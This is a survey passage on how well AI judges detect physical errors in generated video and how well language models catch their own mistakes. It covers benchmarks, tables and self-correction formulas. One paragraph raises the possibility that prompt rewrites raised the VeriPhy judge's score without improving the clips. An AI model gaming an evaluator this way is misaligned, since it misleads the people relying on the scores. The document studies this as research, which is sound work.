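*Physion-Eval* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison of human and model judges. It uses 2,486 real recordings of physical processes such as pouring, cutting and burning. Five generators (Kling 2.5, Wan 2.2, Hailuo 2.3, Sora 2 and the fast version of Veo 3.1) were given the opening frame and a caption of each recording. This produced 12,718 clips, some third-person and some from the first-person viewpoint of whoever was doing the task. Ninety annotators with science or engineering degrees then looked for physical glitches. Two annotators examined each clip independently, and a senior annotator settled any disagreement.

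They found at least one glitch in 83.3% of third-person clips and 93.5% of first-person clips. Kling 2.5 had the lowest rate for third-person clips (73.8%), and Wan 2.2 had the lowest for first-person clips (83.5%). The researchers chose scenes with clear physical interactions, so the rates for everyday prompts are probably lower. The first two authors and the last author work for Physion Labs, a company in this field that may benefit if existing judges look inadequate.

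To test detection, they recruited 16 untrained viewers with no connection to the authors and collected more than 12,000 judgements. Half the clips were real recordings. The other half were generated, and the researchers had already confirmed that each contained a clear glitch. Ten vision-language models judged clips too. The study reports the results as Youden's J:

J = recall − false alarm rate

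A detector that guesses has a J of 0, and a perfect one has a J of 1. If a detector gives only yes-or-no verdicts, its AUC is (1 + J)/2.

The viewers' J ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for third-person clips and from 0.48 to 0.62 for first-person ones, depending on the generator. No model scored above 0.19 on third-person clips or 0.10 on first-person ones. Gemini 3.0 Pro, the strongest judge overall, missed 74.4% of the faulty third-person clips and 90.1% of the faulty first-person ones.

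*VeriPhy* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists the averages for every judge. Each false alarm rate in the last column is the share of faulty clips flagged minus the average J. These rates are rough estimates, partly because the original study counted any negative J as zero.

| Judge | Faulty clips flagged | J, third-person | J, first-person | False alarm rate (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained viewers | 52.7% | 0.31 | 0.56 | 9% |
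| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 16.9% | 0.11 | 0.06 | 8–9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 14.4% | 0.03 | 0.01 | 12% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 10.7% | 0.06 | 0.02 | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10.5% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 7% |
| Cosmos Reason 2 | 1.2% | 0.01 | 0.01 | Under 1% |

Gemini 3.0 Pro raised about as many false alarms as the viewers but caught only a third as many faulty clips, so a stricter threshold for calling a clip unrealistic does not fully explain the gap. Its J, averaged over both viewpoints, corresponds to an AUC of 0.54, compared with 0.72 for the viewers.

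In a study by Zhang and colleagues, untrained viewers missed almost half of the faulty clips, even though the researchers had picked clips with clear glitches. The researchers' claim that untrained people "reliably detect" physical inconsistencies is therefore overstated. The viewers may have missed so many partly because the instructions told them to call a clip realistic unless they saw a clear glitch.

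The viewers may also have outscored the models partly by using clues unrelated to physics. All the faulty clips were generated and all the physically correct ones were real, so a viewer who recognised the look of generated video would score well without noticing any physical error. The researchers trimmed the clips and never showed one viewer both versions of a scene, but neither step removes differences in texture. The models could have used the same clue, which makes their scores look even worse.

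Such a judge hardly helps a user who wants to filter clips. Suppose 83.3% of a generator's clips are faulty and the judge catches 25.6% of them, as Gemini did in third-person clips, with a false alarm rate of 8.5%. About 80% of the clips that pass will still be faulty.

Showing the models more frames did not fix this. On Kling's third-person clips, Gemini's J fell from 0.14 at one frame per second to 0.08 at ten. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 reason at length before answering changed J by about 0.02 at most. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models' image encoders lose brief visual details, which later reasoning in words cannot recover. If so, a judge could know the relevant physical law and still miss a violation of it.

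A judge may also reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. In one clip, a piece of melting ice sprays water without cause and then grows. Gemini 3.1 Pro called the clip unrealistic but cited a shadow that was not there.

Developers have released stronger models since this study, and some may do better. Outsiders cannot easily check, because the public release leaves out the real recordings for copyright reasons. Xu and colleagues point out that the release therefore cannot be used to measure false alarms.

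### What training adds

Judges may do badly because they have seen very little impossible footage and treat any clip as real. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *PhyDetEx*, tested this by changing only what they told the judge about the source of the clips. When told nothing, the model InternVL2.5-26B flagged 65% of the physically impossible clips and wrongly flagged 22% of the real ones. When told that the clips were generated, it flagged 90% of the impossible clips but also 48% of the real ones.

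They conclude that such models have a latent understanding of physics, but that assuming a video is authentic suppresses it. This model's verdicts do not support that, because its J hardly changed (0.43 before and 0.42 after). The new prompt mostly made it more likely to flag any video. The model's improved explanations are better evidence for their view, as is the rise in J from 0.29 to 0.36 for a smaller version, InternVL2.5-8B.

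Wang and colleagues then trained a judge on 2,588 pairs of clips. For each pair, they took a real clip, had a language model rewrite its caption to include something impossible, and gave the new caption to a video generator. A vision-language model, told that the clips were generated, kept only those that showed the impossible event. The researchers used the pairs to fine-tune Qwen2.5-VL-7B to give a verdict and an explanation, adjusting a small set of added parameters.

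The test had 250 faulty clips and 250 sound ones. Generators had produced the faulty clips from ordinary prompts, and people had identified the errors in them. Some of the sound clips were also generated, so a judge could not get a perfect score just by telling generated clips from real ones. Training raised recall from 57% to 76% and lowered the false alarm rate from 14% to 11%, so the trained judge was better at telling faulty clips from sound ones.

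In every training pair, though, the physically correct clip is real and the faulty one is generated, so the judge can learn to tell real footage from generated footage, which is the shortcut the test is designed to block. The filtering also removes any error that the vision-language model could not see. The judge therefore trains on errors that a similar model can already recognise with a hint, and gets little practice on subtler ones such as the wrong arrival time in the ramp clip.

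Another approach is to improve how the judge follows motion. Many vision-language models encode each frame separately and lose track of what moved where. *TRAVL* (Motamed, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds a component that uses tracking software to follow small patches of the picture from frame to frame. When the model combines information across time, it can link only patches on the same path. If a duck vanishes in mid-air and reappears elsewhere, the break in its path should be easier to detect. The training set of 3,482 videos includes 894 faulty clips that commercial generators made from scenes in the original Physics-IQ study, which Saman Motamed also led.

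The researchers tested the method on 150 real clips and 150 generated ones that start from the same frames but contain a clear physical violation. The table shows the effect of training in both studies. The two tests use different clips, so only rows from the same test are comparable.

| Judge | Test | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained for this task | *PhyDetEx* | 57% | 14% |
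| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained on pairs | *PhyDetEx* | 76% | 11% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, untrained for this task | *TRAVL* | 10% | 1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, trained without tracking | *TRAVL* | 83% | 55% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, trained with tracking | *TRAVL* | 84% | 43% |

Ordinary training made LLaVA-NeXT flag more than half of the real clips. Tracking reduced those false alarms without lowering recall, so it improved discrimination, but a judge that still rejects 43% of real clips is of little use for screening. Motamed and colleagues rightly note that the untrained model's near-perfect record on real clips is misleading because it calls almost everything plausible, but the trained model's false alarms are still a problem.

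People also checked whether the judges described the clips correctly. The version with tracking correctly described only 53% of the faulty clips, although it flagged 84% of them when asked for a simple verdict. Many of its correct verdicts may therefore have been based on something other than the violation.

A judge's results on one set of faulty clips are a poor guide to its results on another. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly described 41% of the violations in the *TRAVL* test and made no mistakes on the real clips, but in *Physion-Eval* it flagged only about 10% of the faulty clips. The questions were worded differently, and *TRAVL* regenerated clips until the violation was obvious, so both the prompt and the difficulty of the clips may have contributed to the gap.

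The same problem arises when researchers use a trained judge to rank generators. Wang and colleagues' judge passed 86% of the clips that Sora 2 made from 50 prompts. If the judge were as accurate on these clips as on its test, only about 5% would be faulty. Annotators in *Physion-Eval* found glitches in 79% of Sora 2's third-person clips. They worked with different scenes and counted even barely noticeable glitches, but a gap this large suggests that the judge misses many of Sora 2's errors. That would fit Li's suspicion, from work on maths problems, that stronger models make errors that are harder to detect.

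### Measuring the clip with separate tools

Another way to judge a clip is to measure it. In VeriPhy, a system that Xu and colleagues built, a language model first breaks the prompt into claims that can be checked and decides how to test each one, without seeing the video. If the prompt describes a basketball bouncing off a wall, the claims might be that there is a ball, that it touches the wall and that it comes back.

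Separate programs then examine the clip. One finds and follows objects, and others count them, estimate depth, read text on signs or detect sounds. The system uses eleven physical measurements, such as how far an object moves, whether two objects touch and which of two events starts first. It subtracts camera movement and expresses distances as multiples of the object's radius, which avoids converting pixels into metres. Fixed rules mark each claim as supported, contradicted or unknown, and the system labels the clip implausible if any claim is contradicted.

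One prompt required a dolphin to move down and disappear. The tracking program found that the dolphin moved up by about two radii and stayed visible in all 121 frames, contradicting both requirements. Anyone who doubts the verdict can look up these numbers, which isn't possible when a model only answers "implausible".

VeriPhy's extra steps hardly increased recall. People had marked 304 flaws in 149 generated clips, and VeriPhy found 228 of them (75%). The same vision-language model found 222 (73%) when it was shown each clip and asked to list the flaws. That took one call per clip, while VeriPhy averaged 14. A method that turned the prompt into yes-or-no questions found 164 (54%).

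Even the difference of six flaws is hard to attribute to the measurements, because VeriPhy also gets a second opinion from a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on claims that its main model has accepted. GPT-5.6 Sol overturned the first verdict in 83 of the 228 successful cases. The simple prompt had no such help. The researchers also developed VeriPhy on these clips, so it could do worse on new ones.

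Only 26% of VeriPhy's 871 findings matched a flaw that an annotator had marked. Some of the others may be real flaws that the annotator missed, since only one person marked each clip. The set also contains no flawless clips, so nobody can calculate a false alarm rate from it.

Few of the 304 flaws were strictly physical errors. Most were things the prompt asked for that did not happen, or mistakes in number, identity or text. Only seven concerned physical motion, and VeriPhy found four of them. Of its 227 attempts at physical measurement, 166 ended in an abstention, most often because the system could not confirm that it had found the right object. Outside checks on video were expected to have difficulty getting reliable measurements from pixels, and these results show that the difficulty is large in practice.

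VeriPhy also checks what the prompt requires, and a prompt rarely states the laws of physics. A prompt for two blocks sliding down identical ramps does not include the rule that they should arrive together. The system has tools for comparing the times of events, but the language model would have to supply that rule as a claim. In an interim test on 543 clips with glitches reported in *Physion-Eval*, VeriPhy made a finding that matched the human report for 18%.

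Xu and colleagues also tried using the verdicts to repair clips. When VeriPhy found a fault, a language model rewrote the prompt to correct it, and the generator Cosmos3-Nano made a new clip. VeriPhy rated 49 of the 65 regenerated clips plausible, after rating all 65 originals implausible. But across the full set of 589 clips, the average physics score from an independent automated rater did not improve. It was 3.59 before the repairs and 3.58 after.

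The researchers say that either the rater missed a real improvement or the rewrites raised VeriPhy's score without improving the clips. Some of the rise could also be due to chance. If a judge's scores contain random errors, clips selected for low scores will tend to score higher the next time, even if they haven't improved. Higher scores from the same judge that selected the clips are therefore not enough to show that the repairs worked.

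### Surprise without labels

Psychologists test what babies expect by showing them a possible event and an impossible one and measuring which they look at for longer. Researchers have adapted this method, known as violation of expectation, for AI. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025), by Quentin Garrido and colleagues, applies it to V-JEPA, a network of the kind that LeCun favours.

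The test uses pairs of scenes that match except for one impossible event. In one scene, for example, a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out on the other side, and in its partner the ball never reappears. V-JEPA sees the opening frames and predicts its own internal representation of the frames that follow. It then processes the actual frames, and the difference between the two is its surprise:

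surprise = ‖predicted representation − actual representation‖

The program repeats this along the clip and combines the results, for example by averaging them. The scene with the higher surprise counts as the impossible one. The researchers gave the network no labelled examples of impossible events and no extra training for the task, so its surprise depends entirely on what it learned by predicting natural videos.

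V-JEPA's surprise and a diffusion model's residual both measure prediction error. But V-JEPA does not have to predict details such as the exact folds of a fluttering cloth, so a missing ball should stand out more.

On simple test scenes, V-JEPA picked out the impossible event much more often than chance. Networks that predict pixels and vision-language models that answer in words scored closer to chance. This supports LeCun's claim that his approach can flag impossible events, and V-JEPA did it without the labelled examples that Joseph and colleagues' probes needed.

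Surprise shares two limits with the residual, though. Picking the stranger of two matched scenes is easier than judging a single clip, and a physically possible event that rarely appears in videos could produce as much surprise as an impossible one.

IntPhys 2, a benchmark released in 2025, makes the task harder with more complex and realistic simulated scenes. It tests whether models notice when objects stop existing while hidden, change their properties, skip along their paths or pass through one another. People scored almost perfectly, but most models scored around 50%, the level expected from guessing. Esmati and colleagues' trained probes did only somewhat better. The violations in IntPhys 2 are cruder than the one in the ramp clip, where nothing vanishes or changes shape.

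A weak judge can still help choose between a generator's candidate clips. WMReward uses V-JEPA 2 to do this, and to steer clips during generation, by treating low surprise as a reward. In Hassan and colleagues' comparison, however, WMReward did no better than the generator's own refined residual. Prediction in an abstract space may be a better way to notice a vanished ball, but that comparison provides no evidence that it is better at ranking a generator's actual mistakes.

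V-JEPA learned from recorded video, without pushing, dropping or measuring anything. Its success on the simple scenes is strong evidence that a system can notice some physical errors without interacting with the world. It also refutes the broad form of premise 4, that recorded video can teach a network only which pixels tend to occur together.

The results on IntPhys 2 support only a narrow version of that conclusion. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) has a more pessimistic title, but "more than visual data" need not mean a body. The missing ingredient could be action, touch, a longer memory or some built-in way of keeping track of objects. We cannot tell which from the poor scores of models trained only on video, because those scores do not show how the same models would do with any one of these added.

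## How well language models find errors in their own text

Unlike a pure video generator, a language model can read its finished output and state in words whether the text contains a mistake. Early studies of this ability seem to conflict, partly because some measured whether a model could tell its good answers from its bad ones, while others measured whether it could improve its answers.

### Early findings

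*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. After a model answered a question, the researchers showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. They used the probability it gave to "True" as its confidence. The largest model's answers were right far more often when its confidence was above 50% than they were overall, and this gap grew with model size.

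Without examples in the prompt, the models' confidence that their own answers were correct was badly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Showing a model five of its own answers before asking about one of them improved its judgement of short answers, but helped less with programs and worked maths solutions. For models of every size, answers from smaller models were easier to judge than answers from larger ones.

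The researchers then trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer it correctly. To label each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and counted the correct ones. After training on trivia, the largest model's predictions had an AUC of 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.62 on school maths problems and 0.61 on finishing a story. Adding three other kinds of task to the training raised the AUC on school maths problems to 0.75, even though the training still included no problems of that kind.

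*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could correct their own answers. Each model answered a question, then reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds.

| Model and task | First answer | After two unaided reviews | After reviews that stop once the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
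| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Some earlier studies reported gains from self-correction, but they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, as in the last column. That help alone can produce most of the gain. On the common-sense questions, which have five options, replacing each wrong answer with a random untried option, up to twice, would fix half the errors and raise GPT-3.5's score to 87.9%, almost as high as the 89.7% it reached by revising its own answers with that help.

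The wording of the review request also affects the score. GPT-4 Turbo scored 84.0% on the common-sense questions without a review, and between 74.5% and 81.5% after one review, depending on which of three wordings the request used.

Huang and colleagues also point out that a fair comparison should allow for the extra computation a review takes. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated their answers for two rounds, producing nine responses in all, got 83.0% of maths problems right. A majority vote among nine independent answers got 88.2%.

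*The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu et al., 2024) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 sets of language tasks to test whether models recognise good answers as well as they produce them. On ten of the sets, at least one of the models wrote better answers than people but was worse than people at picking the right answer from a list. GPT-4 picked the right summary of a document every time when the wrong options were easy to rule out, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. GPT-4 also made mistakes about its own writing. It wrote a story in which friends spent years "sketching designs" for a house, then answered that the story mentioned only one design.

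The two tasks being compared aren't equally hard. Any acceptable written answer counts as a success, but the multiple-choice test requires one particular answer and may include options chosen to mislead. GPT-4's 19% therefore doesn't measure how often it would notice an error in its own summary. The questions about its own stories come closer to measuring this.

### When a review raises accuracy

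Reviewing its own answers can lower a language model's accuracy even when its judgements of them are much better than chance. The results of Huang and colleagues therefore don't establish their conclusion that language models cannot properly judge their own reasoning.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, give a formula that shows why. Let *keep* be the chance that a right answer stays right after a review, and *fix* the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. If A₀ is the accuracy of the first answers, then after one review:

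A₁ = A₀ · keep + (1 − A₀) · fix

If both chances stay the same from round to round, repeated reviews bring the accuracy towards a limit that doesn't depend on A₀:

limit = fix / (1 − keep + fix)

Suppose a model reviews its answers, fixing half the wrong ones and keeping 95% of the right ones. The review raises its accuracy only if it starts below about 91%. One review would take a model from 60% to 77%, but would lower a model at 95% to about 93%. A model that is usually right has few errors to fix and many right answers to lose, so review helps only if it very rarely mistakes a right answer for a wrong one. GPT-4, for example, started at 95.5% on school maths and became less accurate after reviewing its answers.

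The formula also explains the last column of the table. If researchers stop the revisions as soon as an answer is right, *keep* is 1 and the limit is 100%, even if the model rarely fixes an error.

Yang and colleagues found that the formula closely matched the results of five rounds of review with older models. It may be less accurate over many rounds, since the errors that remain after several reviews are probably the ones the model is least able to fix.

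### The same error in two places

Many newer models correct themselves in the reasoning they write before answering, so their first answer already reflects some review. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) investigates why models without such reasoning so often fail to correct their errors.

When a model fails to correct an error, it may lack the necessary knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. To separate these explanations, Tsui put the same error in two places. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and suggests that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the model's own reply already begins with "The answer is 3". The model then continues from there. Tsui defines the blind spot as:

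blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply) / (accuracy when the error is in the user's message)

One model reached the right answer 36.3% of the time after an error in its own reply and 55.6% of the time after the same error in the user's message. Its blind spot, the relative drop in accuracy when the error is in its own reply, is 1 − 0.363/0.556, or about 35%.

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 openly available models without built-in reasoning, on tests ranging from trivial questions to multi-step maths. It was 41.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

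Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, with no extra training. The table shows how often four models, and a reasoning version of each, reached the right answer after an error in their own reply.

| Model | No prompt to reconsider | With "Wait" added | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
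| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the data that developers use to turn a raw language model into an assistant. In five widely used collections, the typical example contains no words that signal a change of mind, such as "Wait", "But" or "Hmm". In two large collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of those two collections reduced its blind spot by 76%. The model improved on maths too, although almost none of the examples were about maths, so it had apparently learned a general habit of reconsidering.

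Tsui also found a cause in the hidden states of two small networks. These states differ consistently depending on whether the error is in the user's message or the model's reply. Shifting them towards the "user's message" state made the models correct more of the errors in their own replies. The word "Wait" barely moves them in that direction, so it must work in some other way.

Marcus thinks language models lack world models, while Broersen thinks they may have knowledge but don't act on it. Broersen's account better fits the errors in Tsui's tests, because a model that corrects a user's mistake has the knowledge to correct its own.

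The results are less encouraging for errors that the models made themselves. When Tsui presented these errors as if they came from the user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui reasonably treats this as a minimum for the share that the models had the knowledge to catch, but around nine in ten errors went uncorrected even when attributed to the user. The 64.5% figure describes inserted errors, most of which were probably easier to spot.

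The tests also contain only faulty answers, so they can't measure how often a model flags a correct answer as wrong. "Wait" suggests that something is wrong, and a model that responds to that suggestion may also abandon correct answers, as GPT-3.5 did when Huang and colleagues asked it to review its work.

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, with some exceptions. One small model trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 had a blind spot of 49% on the trivial questions.

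### Repair without a diagnosis

Li asked three models to name the first wrong step in their faulty maths solutions, then gave them that location as a hint for repairing the solutions. The hint should make repair easier if the model has located its mistake correctly. With the hint, GPT-3.5 repaired 26 of 168 solutions, down from 45 without it, and Claude 3 Haiku repaired 19 of 148, down from 43. DeepSeek improved from 5 to 8 of 30, although Li states in the summary that hints hurt all the models. Li did not check whether the locations were right, so the hints may have failed because they pointed to the wrong step.

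Li also let the models check and re-solve each problem up to three times. GPT-3.5 then repaired 68% of its faulty solutions and Claude 61%, compared with 27% and 29% in the single attempt. Simple repetition could explain these gains without careful reflection, since three independent attempts at the single-attempt rates would repair 61% and 64%. Because Li started only with wrong solutions, the experiment could not measure how often the models would change right answers to wrong ones.

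### Which tasks benefit from a second look

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested newer models on several tasks without outside feedback. One task was Boolean satisfiability (SAT), in which the model gets a list of conditions such as "A is true or B is false" and has to make each variable true or false so that every condition is met. Finding such values can be very hard, but checking them only requires going through the list. Another task used multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level knowledge and reasoning.

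The published results give the shares of wrong answers that each model fixed and of right answers that it spoiled.

| Model | SAT: wrong answers fixed | SAT: right answers spoiled | Expert questions: wrong answers fixed | Expert questions: right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% | 6% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | Under 1% | 17% | 63% |
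| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | Under 1% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 100% | 0% | 16% | 27% |

(Gemini Pro is Gemini 3 Pro for SAT and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro for the expert questions. It had only 3% of the SAT problems left to fix.)

On SAT, the models were good at telling which answers to change. This is a marked improvement on 2024, when Kambhampati and colleagues found that GPT-4 was no better at checking a graph colouring, a similar task, than at producing one.

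On the expert questions, by contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5's overall accuracy rose from 11.0% to 13.5%, even though it changed more than three-quarters of its right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy could still rise because the model had so few right answers to lose. Guessing among nine options would give an accuracy of about 11%, so many of those right answers were probably luck. The rise is therefore poor evidence that the model detected its errors.

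According to Yang and colleagues' formula, if Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite kept fixing wrong answers and spoiling right ones at the rates in the table, repeated reviews would bring its accuracy to about 99% on SAT but only about 26% on the expert questions.

Stav and colleagues also examined each task in BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. They had two language models rate how easy each task's answers were to check. Reviews tended to help more on tasks whose answers were easier to check (a correlation of 0.65). Reviews helped very little, or did harm, on tasks that required neither checking nor much reasoning, such as recommending a film.

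A model that reviews its own answers can also start changing them out of habit. In Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue when reviewing it in about 99% of turns, which lowered its score.

These comparisons have the weakness Huang and colleagues identified, because Stav and colleagues did not test whether a majority vote using similar compute would have done as well. A vote might do poorly on SAT, where ten attempts could easily give ten different answers, but it is a strong alternative on multiple-choice questions.

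*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan et al., 2025) compared several self-correction methods, averaging results over a range of models. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, having the model criticise and revise its answer raised accuracy from 18.6% to 40.7%. GPQA normally has four options, so guessing would score 25%. The initial accuracy was below that, which suggests that something besides difficulty, such as the prompt, lowered the score.

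On school maths, the same method raised scores by 5.3 percentage points, but asking the models to reason step by step from the start raised them by 5.5. On programming, the score rose from 72.7% to 77.0% when the model wrote and answered its own checking questions, but fell from 72.7% to 67.5% with a more general review. Each set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

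### Measuring how much the answers vary

A detector can also measure how much a model's answers to the same question vary, instead of relying on the model's assessment of its own answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed this idea for errors they call confabulations, which are wrong and arbitrary. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains that these typically occur when a model lacks the knowledge to answer a question but answers anyway, so it gives incompatible answers when the question is repeated. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai.

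Simply counting different answers would not work, because a model can express the same idea in many ways. "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" are three strings of text with one meaning. The method therefore has three steps, which *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* summarises. A program samples several answers to the same question, uses a language model to group those that mean the same thing, and calculates the entropy of the groups, a measure of how spread out they are. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, then:

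entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

If all the answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. Suppose that out of ten answers to the birthday question, four mean 3 July, three mean 15 June, two mean 1 January and one means 9 March. The entropy is then 1.85. The table compares this with three other imaginary cases.

| Ten sampled answers | Entropy by wording | Entropy by meaning | Are the answers right? |
|---|---|---|---|
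| "Canberra" as the capital of Australia, in five wordings used twice each | 2.32 | 0 | Yes |
| Four birthdays, given 4, 3, 2 and 1 times in the same format | 1.85 | 1.85 | At most four of the ten |
| Ten different birthdays | 3.32 | 3.32 | At most one of the ten |
| "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, in the same words every time | 0 | 0 | No |

Grouping by meaning helps because entropy by wording would make the correct, consistent answer in the first row look more doubtful than the guesses in the second. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, semantic entropy detected errors better than token-level confidence measures, both in question answering and in longer text. Semantic entropy requires no retraining or access to hidden states, but the model must answer each question several times.

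The method misses the error in the last row because a model that has learned a falsehood and repeats it every time gets the same score as one that is consistently right. Farquhar and colleagues say they aim to detect only a subset of false outputs.

Errors that a model repeats when asked again are not rare. When Kalai and colleagues had GPT-5 answer each question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed, nearly a third of its wrong answers still passed the check. Sampling more answers would probably catch some of these, but not the ones the model gives every time.

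The method can also flag correct answers as errors when a question has many right answers. For example, a model asked for a non-prime number between 2 and 100 could give ten different correct answers, which would produce the highest possible entropy for ten samples.

### Probes for invented details

A probe reads a model's hidden states as the model writes, so it can flag an error without sampling more answers. *OpenHalDet* pointed out that such methods need full access to the model, but the companies that make the models have that access.

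*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trains probes to judge whether individual entities, such as names or dates, are supported or invented. The training data combine long answers with short answers to trivia questions. The tests include 2,000 prompts for long answers, medical questions unlike those in the training data, and maths problems. Maths solutions contain no entities, so each solution gets the score of its most suspicious token.

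*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that entities are convenient to check because a name begins and ends at definite tokens, so a probe can assess it immediately. Checking a complete claim often means waiting for the model to finish the sentence and then extracting the claim in a separate step. The paper also argues that linear probes pick up only shallow patterns and that a probe with layers of its own detects false details better. As in the Othello experiments, a more powerful probe might compute some of the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. That matters less here, because a user who wants to catch errors doesn't care which network detects them.

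Focusing on names and dates misses errors that involve neither. For example, "The heavier block reaches the bottom first" contains no name or date to look up, but it is false when the blocks slide down identical ramps.

A probe, which is a classifier that reads a model's hidden states, could in principle catch a falsehood that the model repeats consistently, if those states differ from the ones behind a true statement. But *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* found that such classifiers did far worse on errors that drew on stored knowledge than on other errors. If a model learned a falsehood from its training text in the same way as it learned true facts, its hidden states may differ little between the two.

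### Training a model to check itself

Tsui's experiment with 5,306 examples shows that training can make a model reconsider more often, but training it to reconsider well is harder. In 2024, Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning to train a model on its own pairs of first and second attempts. SCoRe rewards correct answers and adds a bonus when the second attempt corrects a wrong first one. On a set of competition maths problems, a second attempt lowered the original Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4%. After SCoRe training, a second attempt raised the model's accuracy from 60.0% to 64.4%.

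SCoRe rewards final answers, which a program can compare with an answer key. That isn't enough for proofs, because a proof can reach a true conclusion by faulty steps. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a system that alternates between training a generator to write proofs and training a verifier to find faults in them. As the verifier improves, it gives the generator better feedback, and the generator's harder proofs become new training material for the verifier. Training also rewards the generator for finding and fixing faults in its own proof before submitting it.

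A verifier can give the right verdict while citing a fault that does not exist, much as Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly rejected a video of melting ice because of an imaginary shadow. *DeepSeekMath-V2* therefore adds a step called meta-verification, which checks whether the faults cited by the verifier are real. The paper reports that this greatly reduced the number of invented faults.

The system also labels new proofs without human help by using more computation for verification. This allows training on proofs that would take people a long time to check, but it has the same weakness as semantic entropy. If the verifier misses a certain kind of fault every time, running it more often will not reveal the fault, and the generator could then be trained to treat such proofs as sound.

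*DeepSeekMath-V2* reports strong results in competition mathematics and concludes that language models can develop meaningful self-evaluation for complex reasoning. Good proofs are only indirect evidence for that conclusion, because a model could write better proofs without getting better at checking them. They are consistent, though, with Stav and colleagues' results, in which review works best when the model can recheck the answer step by step.

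Tie and colleagues found that models fine-tuned for self-correction generally did worse than ordinary models instructed to review their work, though they suggest this was partly because the fine-tuned models were smaller.

### The gap between producing and checking

Self-training of this kind depends on a model being better at checking answers than at producing them. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures this advantage. A model writes several answers to a question and scores each one, and the researchers keep only the high-scoring ones. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. If 60% of all answers and 70% of the kept answers are right, the gap is 10 percentage points.

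The table gives their results for one family of models on school maths, as a percentage of the possible improvement. In the first method, a model scores an answer by the probability it gives to the verdict "correct". In the second, it reasons about the answer before giving a verdict.

| Size of Qwen-1.5 model (billions of parameters) | Immediate verdict | Verdict after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.6% | −0.1% |
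| 1.8 | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| 7 | 7.5% | 4.0% |
| 14 | −6.1% | 1.8% |
| 32 | −2.3% | 3.1% |
| 72 | 4.6% | 3.4% |

A negative figure means that the model preferred its worse answers. With immediate verdicts, the gap grew with model size up to 7 billion parameters but turned negative at 14 billion, which a developer who tested only the smaller models would not have predicted. Verdicts after reasoning were steadier and produced small gains for all but the smallest model. These results count against a simple reading of Kadavath and colleagues' finding that models improve faster at checking than at producing as they grow. However, the Qwen-1.5 models are old and lacked the self-checking training that later models received.

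The size of the gap should also depend on whether a model can work out the answer or has to recall it. A model can check a maths solution by repeating a calculation or solving the problem another way, and it can check a program by working through what the code does with a sample input. A mistake it makes in one attempt may not recur in the next. But a model can't work out Kalai's birthday, so reasoning for longer won't supply the date if the model never learned it, or reveal that the date it learned is wrong.

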